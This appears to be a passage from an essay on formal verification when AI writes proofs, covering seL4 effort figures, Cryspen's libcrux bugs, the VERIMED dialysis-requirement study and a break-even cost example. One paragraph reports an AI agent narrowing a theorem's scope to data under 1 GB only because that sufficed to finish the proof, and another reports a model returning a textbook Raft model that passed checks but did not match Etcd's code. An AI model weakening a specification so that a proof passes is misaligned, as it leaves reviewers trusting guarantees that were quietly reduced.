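Proofs now take much less work to produce. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one mathematician working with an AI agent formalized the Prime Number Theorem in three weeks. The previous formalization took dozens of contributors more than a year. Claude produced its crash-freedom proofs, which total about 180 million lines by OpenNET's count, in a few weeks.

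If an AI system had written seL4's two proofs without human effort, the two specifications would still have taken 0.5 person-years. Leaving out the reusable tools, that would have been almost a fifth of the remaining 2.7 person-years of work, instead of 4%. Whenever a proof failed, someone would still have had to decide whether the specification or the design was wrong.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has already moved to specifications and models. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before anyone can prove that it works, somebody has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether one stalled part of the program can block the others, and what should happen when memory runs out. A prover can't make these decisions, and a valid proof about the order of items doesn't show whether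 a stalled part can block the others.

De Moura made a similar argument in an October interview with Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*. In Lorica's summary, engineers may spend more of their time specifying what software should do and checking whether the specification captures what people want. For a payment system, the specification might require that money never disappears during a transfer and that the system never charges for the same transaction twice.

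Both sources have an interest in this conclusion. Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services. De Moura created Lean and works at AWS, which sells Automated Reasoning checks. But the argument has support from outside the industry. *The Specification Spectrum*, from Imperial College London, describes a "specification inversion", in which someone must write a flawless and complete specification of an AI-written system before anyone can prove that the system is entirely correct.

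Tolmach and Klaus overstate the evidence from seL4 when they write that it took years of expert work on specification "before a single proof mattered". The developers' figures support this only if "specification" includes the two person-years they spent designing the kernel in Haskell.

The blogger kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, argues that a rigorous specification can take much more work than writing the program. He cites a ratio of about three specification and validation engineers to every designer on a typical processor project. But validation includes a lot of testing, so the ratio doesn't measure the work of specification alone. At seL4, the abstract specification took 0.3 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Kruer's stronger point is that specifications often change as people learn from building the system, so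 nobody can write a final one at the start. The 300 changes at seL4 are consistent with this.

### Letting AI write the specification

If AI models could also write reliable specifications, the bottleneck would largely disappear. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original paper on Raft, the algorithm Etcd uses. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same benchmark, the leading AI models' specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

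An AI model can also weaken a specification to finish a proof. The theorem about the compression program lean-zip applies only to data smaller than 1 GB. De Moura explains that an AI agent chose this limit because it was enough to complete the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. The limit does little harm, but somebody has to read the theorem's statement to notice it.

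Unreviewed specifications are good enough for finding bugs. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that study a program, write specifications for it and prove theorems, with almost no human work. On three existing programs, they produced over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. Boris Cherny of Anthropic got 16 proposed fixes from a few prompts asking Claude to formalize one of the company's programs. When the goal is to find bugs, a wrong specification usually causes a false alarm or a missed bug at worst, but in a filter it can lead to the release of a wrong answer.

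### Cryspen's verified cryptography

The company Cryspen maintains encryption libraries with machine-checked proofs. In early February 2026 a critic published a list of bugs in the libraries, and a week later Cryspen published an account of what its proofs do and don't guarantee. The two posts show what can go wrong when a specification is incomplete or covers only part of the code.

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), Cryspen's account, uses HACL* as its older example. Code from this library is in Firefox and Linux. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified code, from which they generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. In nine years they twice found a bug in the specifications and had to change the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in 1,800 lines of unverified C that adapt the library to different machines.

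The critic, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), concentrates on newer libraries and refers to Cryspen as CE Labs. In November 2025, a user reported that one of them, libcrux, produced different keys and signatures on different computers from the same starting value. The fault was in unverified code that stands in for a missing processor instruction. Symbolic Software then found five more faults. For each, it is possible to write down a requirement that would have excluded it:

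| Fault | Missing requirement |
|---|---|
| An attacker can force two parties to use a shared secret consisting entirely of zeros | Reject a secret that is all zeros |
| A message counter returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the encryption reuses values | Never use the same counter value twice |
| Anyone can turn a valid signature into a second valid signature for the same message | Accept only one of the two forms |
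| Key generation throws away 5 of 256 random bits | Use all the random bits |
| A single malformed message crashes the program | Report an error and keep running |

The proofs didn't rule out these bugs because they didn't cover the requirement or the code involved. In the last case, the verified decryption routine correctly reported an error, but unverified code around it turned the error into a crash. Symbolic Software concludes that formal verification is not designed to catch such bugs, which is too strong, because most of these requirements are easy to state formally.

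Several of the repairs took about one line each. The larger cost fell on users who had trusted the label. Symbolic Software objects that the company advertised "the highest level of assurance" and never announced the 2025 bug itself. Bhargavan doesn't dispute the bugs, and takes responsibility for having introduced that one. He writes that verified software can still have bugs, that nobody had yet found one in libcrux's verified code, and that Cryspen is rewriting its documentation to state what it verifies and against which specifications. (Symbolic Software publishes encryption software too, so it is not a neutral party.)

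In a later post, Symbolic Software reports that libcrux contains a wrong specification of a multiplication, which invalidates the proofs for code that uses certain Intel instructions. A wrong specification can be harder to notice than a missing one, because users can look up which parts of a library have no proof, but a proof that relies on a false description of the processor looks like any other proof.

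### When the software or policy changes

The seL4 developers also recorded how much work changes took. A small optimization that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. Adding interrupts and a new way of managing memory took several months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. The effort was most disproportionate for a new way for programs to reply to messages, which affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again because it broke assumptions on which many other proofs relied.

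AI provers should reduce most of this work, since it consists largely of repairing proofs. Cryspen already reruns its proofs on every proposed change to the code and accepts the change only if they pass.

Rerunning the proofs won't reveal that the specification is out of date. Eisele (2026), in *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?*, changed a shopping-cart rule from 30 days to 90 in a program's design documents. The old tests still passed, and every requirement was still linked to its test, but the tests were checking the 30-day rule. A proof based on the old rule would also have stayed valid. If a company changes its refund period and nobody updates the rules, a filter will keep approving answers based on the old period and refusing correct ones.

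### Ways to reduce the cost

The most effective way to save work is to use one specification many times, as with a company policy or the theorem that a program never crashes. Because the seL4 developers could reuse their abstract specification, they later needed only 7.4 person-months to prove that no program can change another's data without permission. That was about a tenth of their estimate for a direct proof about the C code. A specification can't always be reused unchanged, though. Before proving that no program can read another's secrets, the developers spent 18.5 person-months making the abstract specification more precise and repairing the existing proofs.

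De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. To specify a fast route planner, for instance, someone could write a short program that tries every route and keeps the shortest. An AI model then writes the fast version and proves that the two programs always give the same results. People who can't read logic can run the slow program on examples and check whether the results are what they want.

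For existing software, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code into logic with an ordinary program instead of a language model. If the translator makes a mistake, developers can correct the rule that caused it, which fixes every future translation of the same kind. An easier check is to run the formal model and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results.

Another approach is to formalize the same text several times and look for differences, as Hall and Eiers did with the 64 dialysis-machine requirements. A language model translates each requirement five times, and when two translations differ, their system, VERIMED, produces a counterexample, a specific situation that one version allows and the other forbids.

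Two of the requirements limit how much air may be in the blood line. The limit is 0.2 mL when the flow is "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL when it is "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations differed for a flow of exactly 200 mL/min. An engineer can decide which limit should apply there without reading any formulas.

This narrows the search for ambiguity to 12 of the 64 requirements. The other 52 still need some review, because five translations by the same model can share a misreading, as the models did with the gift card in Shashank's tests. A counterexample also can't reveal a requirement missing from every version.

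VERIMED next has the language model reword each ambiguous requirement until all five translations agree. This worked for all 12, but agreement sometimes came at the expense of the meaning. One requirement was that a pump deliver a blood-thinning drug "at the set rate or set volume". The new wording mentions only the rate. A reviewer therefore needs to see the old and new wording side by side. (The exact counts also need some caution, since the paper lists 14 different readings of this requirement, more than five translations could produce.)

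A vetted specification makes later mistakes easier to catch. Hall and Eiers rewrote each of the 64 requirements to introduce a plausible hazard, such as a wrong threshold. None of the altered sets contained a contradiction, so a consistency check would have missed every hazard. Comparing each altered requirement with the original formal version revealed 63 of the 64 hazards. A company that updates a policy could use the same comparison to confirm that the rules changed only where it intended.

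Counterexamples also help language models correct their answers. On 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do, a model that could retry without feedback ended with 55% of its answers verified. Telling the model which requirements it had violated raised this to 80%, and adding a counterexample raised it to 98%. Hall and Eiers didn't test whether counterexamples help people as much.

### A break-even example

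The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a company pays an expert $150 an hour to vet the rules behind its chatbot, and the work takes ten hours. Each time the filter refuses a correct answer, a member of staff spends $5 worth of time dealing with the customer. The vetting pays for itself once it has prevented 300 such refusals:

```
10 hours × $150 = $1,500
$1,500 / $5     = 300 refusals
```

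How soon the company breaks even depends on how many questions the chatbot receives. If 90% of the chatbot's answers were right and vetting raised recall as much as it did for Ryanair's refund policy, from 25% to 45.5%, vetting would prevent about 18 refusals per 100 questions. The company would then break even after about 1,600 questions, which a busy chatbot can receive in a day. If a specification is used for only one question, such as the statement of a single theorem, ten hours of vetting would be worthwhile only if a refusal cost at least $1,500.

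Preventing errors helps the company recover the cost of a specification sooner. If each wrong answer costs the company $100 and vetting prevents five, the company has saved $500 and needs to avoid only 200 refusals to recover the rest.

Policy changes lengthen the time needed to recover the cost of a specification. If each change requires two more hours of vetting, at $300, the company has to prevent another 60 refusals before the next change to cover it. A rule that changes every week and prompts only a few questions may never prevent that many, and sending those questions straight to staff would be cheaper.
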